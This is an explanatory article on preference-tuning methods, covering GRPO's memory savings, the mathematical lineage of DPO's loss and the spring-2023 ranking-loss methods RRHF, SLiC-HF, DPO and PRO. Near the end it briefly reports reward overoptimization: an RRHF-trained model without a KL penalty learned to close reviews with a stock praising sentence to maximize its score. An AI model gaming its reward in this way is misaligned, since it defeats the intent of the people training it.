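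These changes also removed most of PPO's memory problem. PPO keeps four models in memory, while GRPO and RLOO keep three. If a program checks the answers, the reward model is unnecessary. According to the 2025 textbook, many developers of reasoning models have also removed the KL penalty, which makes the reference model unnecessary and leaves only the policy. Removing the penalty is less risky here than in RLHF, because a program that checks a final answer is usually harder to exploit than a reward model.

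Some of the know-how that PPO required is now obsolete, such as how to initialize the value network and how to set $\lambda$. Developers now have to decide other things, including how many responses to sample, whether to divide by the standard deviation and whether to keep the KL penalty. They have written much more of this down than they had for PPO in 2020. *DeepSeekMath* gives its learning rate, batch size, KL weight and number of samples, and textbooks compare the variants line by line. But new uses keep bringing new failures. Almost two years after GRPO was published, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) addressed training that collapses when the algorithm is applied to models that use search tools.

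## How much of DPO's mathematics was already known?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces RLHF's reward model and reinforcement learning with a single loss on preference pairs. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived that loss from an exact formula for the policy that RLHF is meant to produce. The formula was at least 17 years old, and Ziegler and colleagues had included it in OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2. Other researchers had already rearranged it to work out a reward from a policy. DPO's new step was to apply this rearrangement to comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, where the one term that nobody can compute cancels out.

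### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt $x$, the quantity that RLHF maximizes is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reward $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, so the two sums merge into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

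The bottom of this fraction is nearly a policy. It assigns every response a number that is never negative, but the numbers don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, fixes this and gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is then $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

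Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and $\beta$ is 1:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Best policy | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| log(best policy ÷ reference) | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |

The third row sums to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing the row by $Z$ gives the best policy, shown in the fourth row. This policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net value of 1.03. Staying at the reference model has a net value of 0.70, and always choosing the third response has a net value of 0.39, because the penalty is 1.61. Halving $\beta$ reduces the penalty for departing from the reference model and changes the best policy's probabilities to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

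With three responses, this takes a minute on a calculator. For a real language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Even if a developer knew $Z$, they would still need a network that produces the right probabilities, so RLHF uses PPO to move a network toward them.

### Earlier uses of the formula

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, a paper from 2006, wanted a class of reinforcement learning problems that would be easier to solve. In his version, a system left alone moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$. A controller can change these probabilities, but pays the KL divergence between the new ones and the old. The best choice is

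$$p^*_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}\, e^{-v(j)}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\, e^{-v(k)}},$$

where $v(j)$ is the total cost to expect from state $j$ onward. This is the same formula, with the uncontrolled system as the reference model, a negative cost as the reward, and $\beta$ equal to 1. Working with $e^{-v}$ instead of $v$ also made the main equation linear, so Todorov could solve it with standard linear algebra. He used the result to find shortest paths through a network, to approximate ordinary decision problems, and to build a learning algorithm that beat a standard one on the larger of two test problems.

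In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues published maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers costs from an expert's behavior by assuming that the probability of a trajectory falls exponentially with its total cost. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010), Dvijotham and Todorov showed that this is the special case of Todorov's problem in which the uncontrolled system is equally likely to make any available move. In their general formula, the probability of a trajectory is its uncontrolled probability times $e$ to the power of minus its total cost, divided by a number that depends only on the starting state. With a prompt as the starting state and a response as the trajectory, this is the formula from which DPO begins.

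Roboticists reached similar formulas in a different way. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) treated robot control as a series of decisions with immediate rewards. In reward-weighted regression, a robot tries various actions and is then trained to imitate them, with more weight given to those that turned out well. Relative entropy policy search, a later method from Peters and others, sets a limit on the KL divergence instead of penalizing it, which also leads to exponential weights.

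The formula was also familiar in research on language models. Ziegler and colleagues had used it to check how close PPO came to the optimum. A year before DPO, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) reinterpreted it as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is a prior belief about what text should look like, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is evidence about what people want, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues argued that closeness to $\pi^*$ matters more than reward maximization, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models.

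That is very close to DPO. But Korbak and colleagues took the reward model as given and looked for other ways to approximate $\pi^*$, such as filtering the original model's outputs. They did not ask whether the reward model was necessary.

### Turning the formula around

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

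This doesn't look like progress, because $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. It therefore drops out. What remains of each score is the first term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which is called the *implicit reward* and written $\hat r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big).$$

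The last row of the table confirms this. The log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, so the third response is 1 point above the second and 2 points above the first, as in the original rewards. Each log-ratio is lower than the corresponding reward by 1.03, the logarithm of $Z$, and no comparison could reveal this shift.

The remaining step is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to people's choices. The result is the DPO loss:

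$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward as the score. To compute it, a program sums the log-probabilities of each response's tokens under the policy and under the reference model. The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses.

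Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written this way, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Reward functions that differ only by such an amount predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Among them, the DPO formula gives the one for which $Z$ equals 1. In the example, its scores are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97.

### What one training step does

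The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves in the opposite direction, so it makes the preferred response more likely and the other one less likely. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of one half. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no weight. (The derivation in the paper's appendix swaps the two rewards inside $\sigma$, which would give the most weight to the pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The version in the main text is right.)

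The weight also determines where training stops. Suppose the policy in the example has reached its optimum. People who follow the Bradley–Terry model will prefer the third response to the first 88% of the time. Each of those choices has a weight of 0.12, while the opposite choices make up 12% of the data and have a weight of 0.88 each. The two groups push the policy equally in opposite directions, so on average it does not change. Without the weight, the more common choice would have the larger total effect, and the first response would keep losing probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that an unweighted version could make the model degenerate.

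The loss has no separate KL penalty, but $\beta$ serves the same purpose. For the implicit rewards of two responses to differ by 2, their log-ratios must differ by 2 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the same preferences move the policy much farther from the reference model, as in RLHF.

### Who had recovered rewards from policies before?

Economists had done something similar 30 years earlier. They often want to infer a person's preferences from a series of choices, such as a worker's decisions about jobs. The direct method is to guess the preferences, work out the best plan for someone who has them, compare that plan with the data, and start again. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed that the probabilities of people's choices determine the differences in value between their options. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement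 Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), they used this relation to avoid solving the planning problem repeatedly. DPO avoids reinforcement learning for much the same reason.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that a standard version of the economists' model is mathematically the same as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Economists attribute the variation in people's choices to random influences the researcher can't see, while machine-learning researchers attribute it to a bonus for spreading probability over many actions, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. With that reference, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give choice probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The logarithm of 0.67/0.09 is 2, the difference between the first and last rewards.

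Dvijotham and Todorov's 2010 algorithm fitted a value function to an expert's observed moves and then calculated the costs with an explicit formula. They called it the first inverse method to avoid solving the original control problem. This was probably true within inverse reinforcement learning, but economists had been avoiding most of that work since 1993. In one test, the algorithm gave the same result as the maximum-entropy method and ran about 20 times as fast.

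A later version came from Stanford. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, trained agents to imitate experts. Earlier methods had often set two networks against each other, one for the reward and one for the policy. Garg and colleagues trained a single network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$, including the bonus for varied behavior. They then obtained the reward for the action itself by subtracting what the agent could still expect afterward:

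$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $V^\pi(s')$ is its value under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Garg and colleagues called this calculation the *inverse soft Bellman operator* and proved that, for a fixed policy, each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward function.

In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, so that a network for $Q$ could learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. On simulated robot tasks, their method performed about as well as more complicated ones, one of which had ten times as many parameters. But it still had to improve the policy repeatedly by reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every reward changes $Q$ but not the predicted choices, so the method also needed a penalty to keep the values from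 growing without limit. DPO avoids this problem because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

| Work | Data | What it fits | Reinforcement learning or planning still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz and Miller, 1993 | People's choices over time | Choice probabilities, then preferences | No repeated planning |
| Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010 | An expert's moves | Value function | None |
| Garg and colleagues, 2021 | An expert's demonstrations | $Q$ | A variant of Q-learning |
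| Hejna and Sadigh, May 2023 | Comparisons of clips | $Q$ | Repeated policy improvement |
| Rafailov and colleagues, May 2023 | Comparisons of responses to one prompt | The policy itself | None |

Both papers from May 2023 replaced the reward model with an expression calculated from what the agent was already learning. Hejna and Sadigh's has a slightly earlier arXiv identifier. Hejna and Sadigh describe DPO as concurrent work and show in an appendix that it is a special case of their method, in which each comparison involves a single action from a shared starting state. The appendix doesn't establish who saw the language-model case first, because it appears in a version of the paper that also cites work from October 2023.

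Neither group could have built its experiments on the other's preprint, but the papers weren't independent inventions. Both came from Stanford, and both groups had links to *IQ-Learn*. Stefano Ermon co-wrote *IQ-Learn* and the DPO paper, while Hejna and Sadigh thanked two other *IQ-Learn* authors, Divyansh Garg and Chris Cundy, for discussions.

### What DPO's authors credited

The DPO paper credits the formula to earlier work by Peters and Schaal, Peng and colleagues' work on advantage-weighted regression (2019), and two papers on language models, by Korbak and others (2022) and Go and others (2023). It also cites the two language-model papers for the point that estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation. The Korbak paper is not the Bayesian paper of the same year.

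These credits reflect how the project began. According to the DPO paper's list of contributions, Archit Sharma started a discussion about weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, and Rafael Rafailov proposed using language models themselves as reward models and derived the loss. The paper does not cite Todorov, Ziebart or *IQ-Learn*.

A year later, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with DPO, gave a fuller history. It calls the formula "well-known" and cites Ziebart's 2008 paper for it. It credits *IQ-Learn* with first using the mapping between $Q$ and rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, and adds that the earlier methods still needed a loop of reinforcement learning. This is a fair description of *IQ-Learn* and of Hejna and Sadigh's method, but Dvijotham and Todorov, whom the paper doesn't discuss, had avoided such a loop in 2010.

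The closed-form solution that DPO starts from was already known. DPO's new step was to see that the formula's normalizing term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Later accounts can make the formula itself sound like DPO's discovery. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes the closed-form solution as the method's key idea.

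### Why nobody had combined the parts

One reason is that most people who inverted the formula worked with demonstrations rather than comparisons. Canceling $Z$ requires two responses to the same prompt, and a demonstration has only one.

Researchers who did have comparisons usually worked on robots and games, where the cancellation fails. The 2024 paper's analysis shows why. If actions have predictable results, the total reward for a stretch of behavior from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ is

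$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_0) - V^*(s_T),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. Two responses to a prompt share the same $s_0$, and nothing remains to be earned once they end, so both $V^*$ terms disappear from the comparison. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, the clips began in different situations. Wilson and colleagues' clips of 2012 shared a starting state but usually broke off in different ones. DPO's loss would have been wrong for both.

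Language models suit the method unusually well. Writing a token has a completely predictable effect, and the model assigns an exact probability to any response, including one it didn't write. Labelers had also been routinely comparing responses to the same prompt since 2019.

This explains why DPO did not come from robotics, but not why OpenAI's researchers failed to publish it first. Ziegler and colleagues had the formula, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry loss and the right kind of data more than three and a half years before DPO. The remaining algebra takes only a few lines. They probably had little reason to look for it, because PPO worked for them and they had the staff to keep it working. They also thought of the reward model and the policy as separate stages, as Korbak and colleagues still did in 2022.

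By spring 2023, academics had a much stronger motive to find a simpler method than PPO. They could download capable models and large sets of human comparisons, but they struggled to reproduce PPO. Several other groups proposed ways to avoid it within weeks of DPO, which suggests that demand for a simpler method mattered more than any new mathematics. A company may have found the same loss earlier and kept it private, but there is no public evidence of this.

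### When DPO and RLHF give different results

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF holds for exact solutions with unlimited data. Under real conditions it can fail in several ways.

Most importantly, a dataset covers only a few of the possible responses. Suppose that people compare only the first two responses in the example. DPO then requires the second to be 1.63 times as likely as the first, but the loss does not depend on the probability of the third. The policies (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), (0.04, 0.06, 0.90) and (0.38, 0.62, 0.00) all have the same loss. The third response's probability therefore depends on how the network generalizes. In RLHF, the reward model would give the third response a score, possibly a bad one, and the KL penalty would apply to any change in its probability. For the same reason, DPO can reduce the probability of a preferred response, as long as the other response's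 probability falls by a larger factor.

The gap is likely to be wider when another model wrote the responses. Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from the model that wrote them. If that model isn't available, they first train a reference model to imitate the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. A real network can't, so DPO and RLHF may produce different policies when neither can reach $\pi^*$. DPO trains the policy so that its log-ratios best predict the choices in the dataset, while RLHF trains it to best balance reward and penalty on the responses it generates.

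Both methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, but errors in it can affect them differently. If everyone in the data prefers one response to another, the model fits best with an infinite gap between their scores. DPO then pushes the losing response's probability toward zero, however large $\beta$ is. This weakness motivated a later method called IPO. A reward model trained for a limited time would stop at a finite gap, so the KL penalty would still restrain the policy.

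Developers also often run a form of RLHF that the formula doesn't describe. InstructGPT's objective included extra next-token training, so the policy that maximizes it is not $\pi^*$. PPO may stop well short of the optimum, as it did in Ziegler and colleagues' test. An undertrained PPO policy may even be better than the exact solution if the reward model's highest scores are wrong.

DPO's original derivation treats a whole response as a single action, whereas PPO works token by token. This apparent mismatch turned out to be harmless, as Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss token by token in 2024. They suggested that DPO might therefore suit longer tasks, such as conversations with several turns. But their proof assumes that every action has a predictable result. Once a user replies or a search engine returns a page, the next state depends on something outside the model, so the values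 of the states in between no longer cancel exactly and the DPO loss is only an approximation.

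## Why did several groups replace reinforcement learning with a ranking loss in spring 2023?

Between April and June 2023, four groups published methods that train a language model on ranked responses without PPO. RRHF, from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, appeared on April 11, Google's SLiC-HF on May 17, and DPO on May 29. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University and Alibaba, followed on June 30 and presented its method, PRO, as a replacement for PPO.

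All four methods work directly on the probabilities that a model assigns to responses. If a worse response has a higher probability than a better one, ordinary training can correct this. The methods differ in how they compare the probabilities and in who or what decides which response is better.

| | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version (2023) | April 11 | May 17 | May 29 | June 30 |
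| Models trained | LLaMA and Alpaca | T5, 770 million and 11 billion parameters | GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-J, up to 6 billion | LLaMA, 7 billion |
| Human comparisons | Anthropic's | OpenAI's, on Reddit summaries | Both | Anthropic's |
| Reward or ranking model used in training | Yes | In the stronger variant | No | For weighting pairs and ordering longer rankings |

### Ranking losses for summaries

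RRHF and SLiC-HF build on two summarization papers from 2022. A summarizer usually learns to imitate one human-written summary of each document. This doesn't teach it that some of the other summaries it might write are much worse than others. BRIO, a method from Yixin Liu and three co-authors, had the summarizer write several candidates and ranked them by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the human summary. Training then made the higher-ranked candidates more probable than the lower-ranked ones. Google's SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) did much the same later that year.

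Neither BRIO nor SLiC learned from human judgments. RRHF and SLiC-HF replaced ROUGE with learned preferences. Böhm and colleagues had done the same in 2019, but with reinforcement learning, whereas RRHF and SLiC-HF used a ranking loss. RRHF used BRIO's loss without the margin by which a better candidate had to outscore a worse one. SLiC-HF kept SLiC's loss, and five of SLiC's six authors also wrote SLiC-HF.

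### One preference pair under four losses

The four losses can give very different verdicts on the same pair. Suppose that the chosen response is 20 tokens long and the rejected one 12:

| | Log-probability under the policy | Average per token | Log-probability under the reference model | Change from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −2 | −42 | +2 |
| Rejected response | −36 | −3 | −35 | −1 |

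Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the averages per token for the chosen and rejected responses. With SLiC-HF's margin at 1 and DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1, the losses are

$$\text{RRHF:}\quad \max(0,\; p_l - p_w) = \max(0,\, -3 + 2) = 0$$

$$\text{SLiC-HF:}\quad \max\big(0,\; 1 - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) = 1 + 40 - 36 = 5$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad -\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times [2 - (-1)]\big) = -\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.55$$

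$$\text{PRO:}\quad -\log \sigma(p_w - p_l) = -\log \sigma(1) \approx 0.31$$

The losses are on different scales, so the difference between 5 and 0.55 means little. The important difference is in how each loss changes the policy. RRHF's ranking loss does not change it here, because the order is already right. SLiC-HF's loss pushes at full strength until the chosen response is ahead by 1. DPO's and PRO's losses keep pushing, but more weakly as the gap widens.

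Much of the disagreement comes from length. Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so long responses tend to have low totals. The policy here is about 55 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, even though the chosen one has a higher average log-probability per token. The policy therefore ranks the pair incorrectly under SLiC-HF, which compares totals, but correctly under RRHF and PRO, which compare averages. Averaging is fairer to long responses, but the total determines how often the model will write a response.

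DPO also uses totals, but it measures them against the reference model, which has the same bias toward short responses. The reference model was about 1,100 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. Training has cut this ratio to 55, which lowers the DPO loss.

The losses also differ when people disagree about a pair. SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss, as the Paris group did in 2011 to rank robot behaviors, with log-probability as the score. Training on the pair stops once the chosen response is 2.7 times as probable as the other, whether 60% or 95% of people prefer it. DPO is built on the Bradley–Terry model, so its target gap in implicit rewards grows with agreement, from 0.4 at 60% to 2.9 at 95%.

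PRO looks like DPO without a reference model, since it puts the average log-probability into the Bradley–Terry formula as the score. It also handles rankings of $n$ responses, with $y_1$ the best:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{p_i}}.$$

The first term compares the best response with all the others. The second drops the best response and compares the runner-up with the rest, and so on down the list. This is the decades-old Plackett–Luce model, though Song and colleagues present it as their extension of the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues had already written out a DPO loss for it in an appendix.

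RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO each add a second term, omitted from these formulas, that trains the model to imitate a good response, so RRHF would still learn something from this pair. A ranking loss alone only requires one response to be more probable than another, and a model can satisfy it while writing bad text. The imitation term serves roughly the same purpose as the KL penalty, without a frozen copy of the model in memory. When Song and colleagues removed it from PRO, the model's BLEU score (its word overlap with the responses people had chosen) fell from 21.5 to 9.9.

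### Which methods dropped the reward model?

Of the four methods, only DPO and the simpler version of SLiC-HF do without RLHF's reward model.

RRHF collects several responses to each prompt, some from the human dataset and some from the model itself, and scores them all with the same kind of reward model that PPO would use. It drops the value network, the KL penalty and the constant sampling during training, and needs one or two models instead of PPO's four.

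Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of SLiC-HF. The direct version trains on OpenAI's human comparisons. The other version, called sample-and-rank, has the fine-tuned model write eight new summaries of each post, which a separate model then ranks. The researchers tried both a reward model, which judges a single summary as "Good" or "Bad", and a ranking model, which reads two summaries side by side and answers "A" or "B". With the ranking model, the eight summaries go through a knockout tournament of seven matches, each of which supplies a training pair. The ranking model predicted human choices slightly better, at 73.2% against 71.3%, because people had also chosen by comparing two summaries, and a model that does the same loses less information.

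The direct version's summaries kept getting longer during training and never settled at a stable length. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the cause was training on summaries written by other models. A loss on total log-probability may have contributed, because when people prefer the longer summary, the model has to change a lot to make it the more probable one. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose when to stop training, so even the direct version depended partly on a model of human preferences, though not in the loss.

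PRO relies partly on a reward model. With two responses, the human label sets the order, but the full method multiplies the difference between the two averages by the gap in their reward-model scores, so that clear-cut pairs count for more. If that gap is 2, the loss in the example falls from 0.31 to 0.13. If the policy had the order wrong by the same amount, the loss would rise from 1.31 to 2.13. Leaving this step out lowered PRO's score by only 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, so the method could have worked without a reward model for pairs. For longer rankings, Song and colleagues added responses from other language models and ranked them with a reward model.

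One advantage of keeping the reward model is that it can rank new responses from the model being trained. It is also easier to use outside the PPO loop. PPO requires new responses after each update because the policy has changed, and OpenAI's summarization runs generated them in batches of 512. In SLiC-HF, all the samples come from one fixed model, so a developer can generate and score them all beforehand, in parallel. Zhao and colleagues estimated that training then needs a quarter of the memory that PPO needs for model weights.

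RAFT, which researchers in Hong Kong posted two days after RRHF, kept the reward model but used no ranking loss. The language model generates several responses and is trained to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. Meta did something similar for the early versions of Llama 2-Chat.

### Did they match PPO?

Each group reported results at least as good as PPO's. The comparisons are weaker than they sound, though, and for different reasons.

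RRHF's developers had people compare 100 RRHF responses with PPO's responses to the same Anthropic prompts, and concluded that the two methods were about equally good. When two judges compared the same sample of pairs, they agreed only 58% of the time. With so few comparisons and so much disagreement, PPO could have been moderately better or worse without anyone noticing.

SLiC-HF compared summaries from a 770-million-parameter T5 model with those from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model. When T5 was trained with the ranking model, people preferred its summaries in 66% of comparisons. When it was trained with the reward model, the figure was 56%, which was not statistically significant. Length explains some of the advantage, since the T5 summaries averaged 37 words and OpenAI's 33. Among summaries of similar length, Zhao and colleagues found the two models about level. Matching a much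 larger model is still a good result, although the supervised models that the two were trained from had also been level. Human judges did not evaluate summaries from the direct version. The ranking model scored them above human-written summaries 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the best version of SLiC-HF, but this measure favors the best version because it was trained with the same ranking model.

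Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, a GPT-2 model had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and the final score, which let them measure how much reward each method earned at a given distance from the reference model. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO earned the most reward at every distance, even beating a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's real scores. That result is a little suspicious because the two methods have the same optimum, so PPO with a perfect reward should eventually reach it. Most likely, these PPO runs stopped short, as Ziegler and colleagues' had in 2019. The result supports DPO as a practical method, but it isn't evidence that DPO has a better objective.

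The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. When the researchers made the sampling more random, PPO's results got much worse, while DPO's declined less. In a direct comparison, human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 responses, a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Which method GPT-4 preferred in that comparison depended on the wording of the question. It chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. Without the human study, it would have been hard to know which wording to trust.

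Huang and colleagues' later PPO reproduction won nearly 80% of its comparisons on the same dataset. The judge and base model were different, but the gap suggests that a team with more PPO experience could have trained a stronger baseline.

The dialogue test had no usable PPO result. Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model that the makers of trlX had trained on Anthropic's data, but found no prompt or setting with which it beat an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. They used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in, reasoning that it depends on the same reward model. DPO did as well or better while generating one answer per prompt instead of 128. It was also the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 judged better than the ones people had chosen in the dataset.

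The PPO model that Song and colleagues trained was also weak. A separate reward model gave it an average score of 48.9 out of 100, against 48.8 for plain imitation, 52.3 for RRHF and 55.4 for PRO. PPO started from imitation, so a gain of only a tenth of a point means something probably went wrong with it. In the human evaluation, judges preferred PRO to RRHF 40% of the time, preferred RRHF to PRO 22.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. The percentages for the four subsets are all multiples of five, which suggests about 80 questions in total, so PRO's lead of about 32 wins to 18 is promising but not conclusive.

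The same judges compared PRO with the responses that people had chosen in the dataset. PRO won 22.5% of the comparisons and lost 21.25%, a difference of about one question. These numbers don't support Song and colleagues' claim that humans considered PRO's responses better.

These experiments show that a ranking loss beats PPO as most people were able to run it, but not that it beats PPO run by experts. For a university group in 2023, the first comparison was more useful.

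### Was it the loss or the samples?

The RRHF paper tested which parts of the method mattered by comparing reward model scores, which were all negative, so closer to zero is better. Alpaca trained with the full method scored −1.03. Without the ranking loss, so that the model only imitated the best response in each set, it scored −1.14. Training only on the two responses for each prompt in Anthropic's dataset, with none of the model's own samples, gave −1.31. Better samples therefore helped more than the ranking loss did. The trained model's average score was close to the average score of the best response in each training set. The paper concluded that RRHF teaches a model to write on its first attempt what best-of-n would have picked.

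PRO follows the same pattern. Adding one ChatGPT response to each pair raised its score from 55.4 to 68.0, almost level with ChatGPT's own 68.5. Imitating only the top response in each set of three scored 63.8, so the ranking loss added about 4 points and the extra response nearly 13.

In summarization the ranking loss mattered more. Zhao and colleagues trained one model to imitate the best of eight summaries and another with the SLiC-HF loss on pairs from the same kind of samples. Judges saw four summaries of each of 100 posts and picked the best. They chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time, the imitator's 5% and the human-written one 13%. Generating 64 candidates instead of eight made almost no difference. This may be because eight summaries of a short post already cover most of what the model can do, whereas a conversation leaves more room for a qualitatively better response. Length is another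 possible explanation, since SLiC-HF's summaries were about a third longer than the imitator's.

Dropping reinforcement learning did not eliminate overoptimization. In a later experiment, RRHF's developers kept sampling from the model as it trained, as PPO does, and rewarded positive movie reviews without a KL penalty. The average score reached 0.99 out of 1, but the model had learned to end many reviews with "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone."

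### Who knew about whom?

RRHF and RAFT appeared two days apart, so neither group could have used the other's paper. The first version of RRHF cites BRIO. A later version also cites SLiC and describes RAFT as "contemporary".

SLiC-HF came 36 days after RRHF and doesn't cite it. Zhao and colleagues could have read RRHF in time, but they didn't need to, because they already had the loss from their own earlier paper. The two groups probably replaced ROUGE with learned preferences independently, in closely related ranking losses. Like the summarization papers of September 2019, these are concurrent works with a common predecessor.

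DPO is the most independent of the four. It cites none of BRIO, SLiC, RRHF, RAFT or SLiC-HF, and Rafailov and colleagues derived their loss differently. They submitted the paper to NeurIPS, whose deadline was May 17, the day SLiC-HF appeared, so the work was essentially complete before they could have read Google's paper. RRHF had been out for five weeks by then, but nothing in DPO's derivation resembles it.

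PRO is a follow-up to RRHF and DPO. Song and colleagues cite both, borrow the phrasing of DPO's motivation, and use RRHF's code for their comparison, but they don't cite SLiC-HF. Fei Huang of Alibaba is an author of both PRO and RRHF.

In the first half of 2023, robotics researchers also developed three methods that avoid fitting a separate reward function and then training a policy on it. Gaon An and colleagues' *direct preference-based policy optimization*, which is unrelated to DPO despite its name, trains a policy to act more like the preferred of two clips than like the other. It still uses a model that predicts preferences, but only to label extra pairs. OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimization) trains a policy that can imitate many styles of behavior, then searches for the style that best fits people's choices. The third method is Hejna and Sadigh's *Inverse Preference Learning*.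 The three groups' work had little to do with chatbots. They used recorded robot behavior, where a learned reward adds errors that nobody can correct by trying things out.

### Why spring 2023?

Four explanations come up often: the release of ChatGPT, the release of LLaMA, public preference data, and problems with PPO. They don't fit all the methods equally well.

The release of LLaMA is the easiest explanation to test. RRHF and PRO used LLaMA, but SLiC-HF used T5, and DPO used GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. T5, GPT-2 and GPT-J had all been public since 2021 or earlier, so SLiC-HF and DPO would have been possible without LLaMA. LLaMA did make the results more interesting to other people, and Alpaca gave RRHF a convenient starting point.

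All four groups needed public comparisons because none of them collected its own for training. Zhao and colleagues emphasized that OpenAI's comparisons improved a Google model, even though OpenAI's labelers had judged summaries from OpenAI's own models. But OpenAI had released those comparisons in 2020 and Anthropic had released its own in 2022, so the availability of data can't explain why the work took until 2023.

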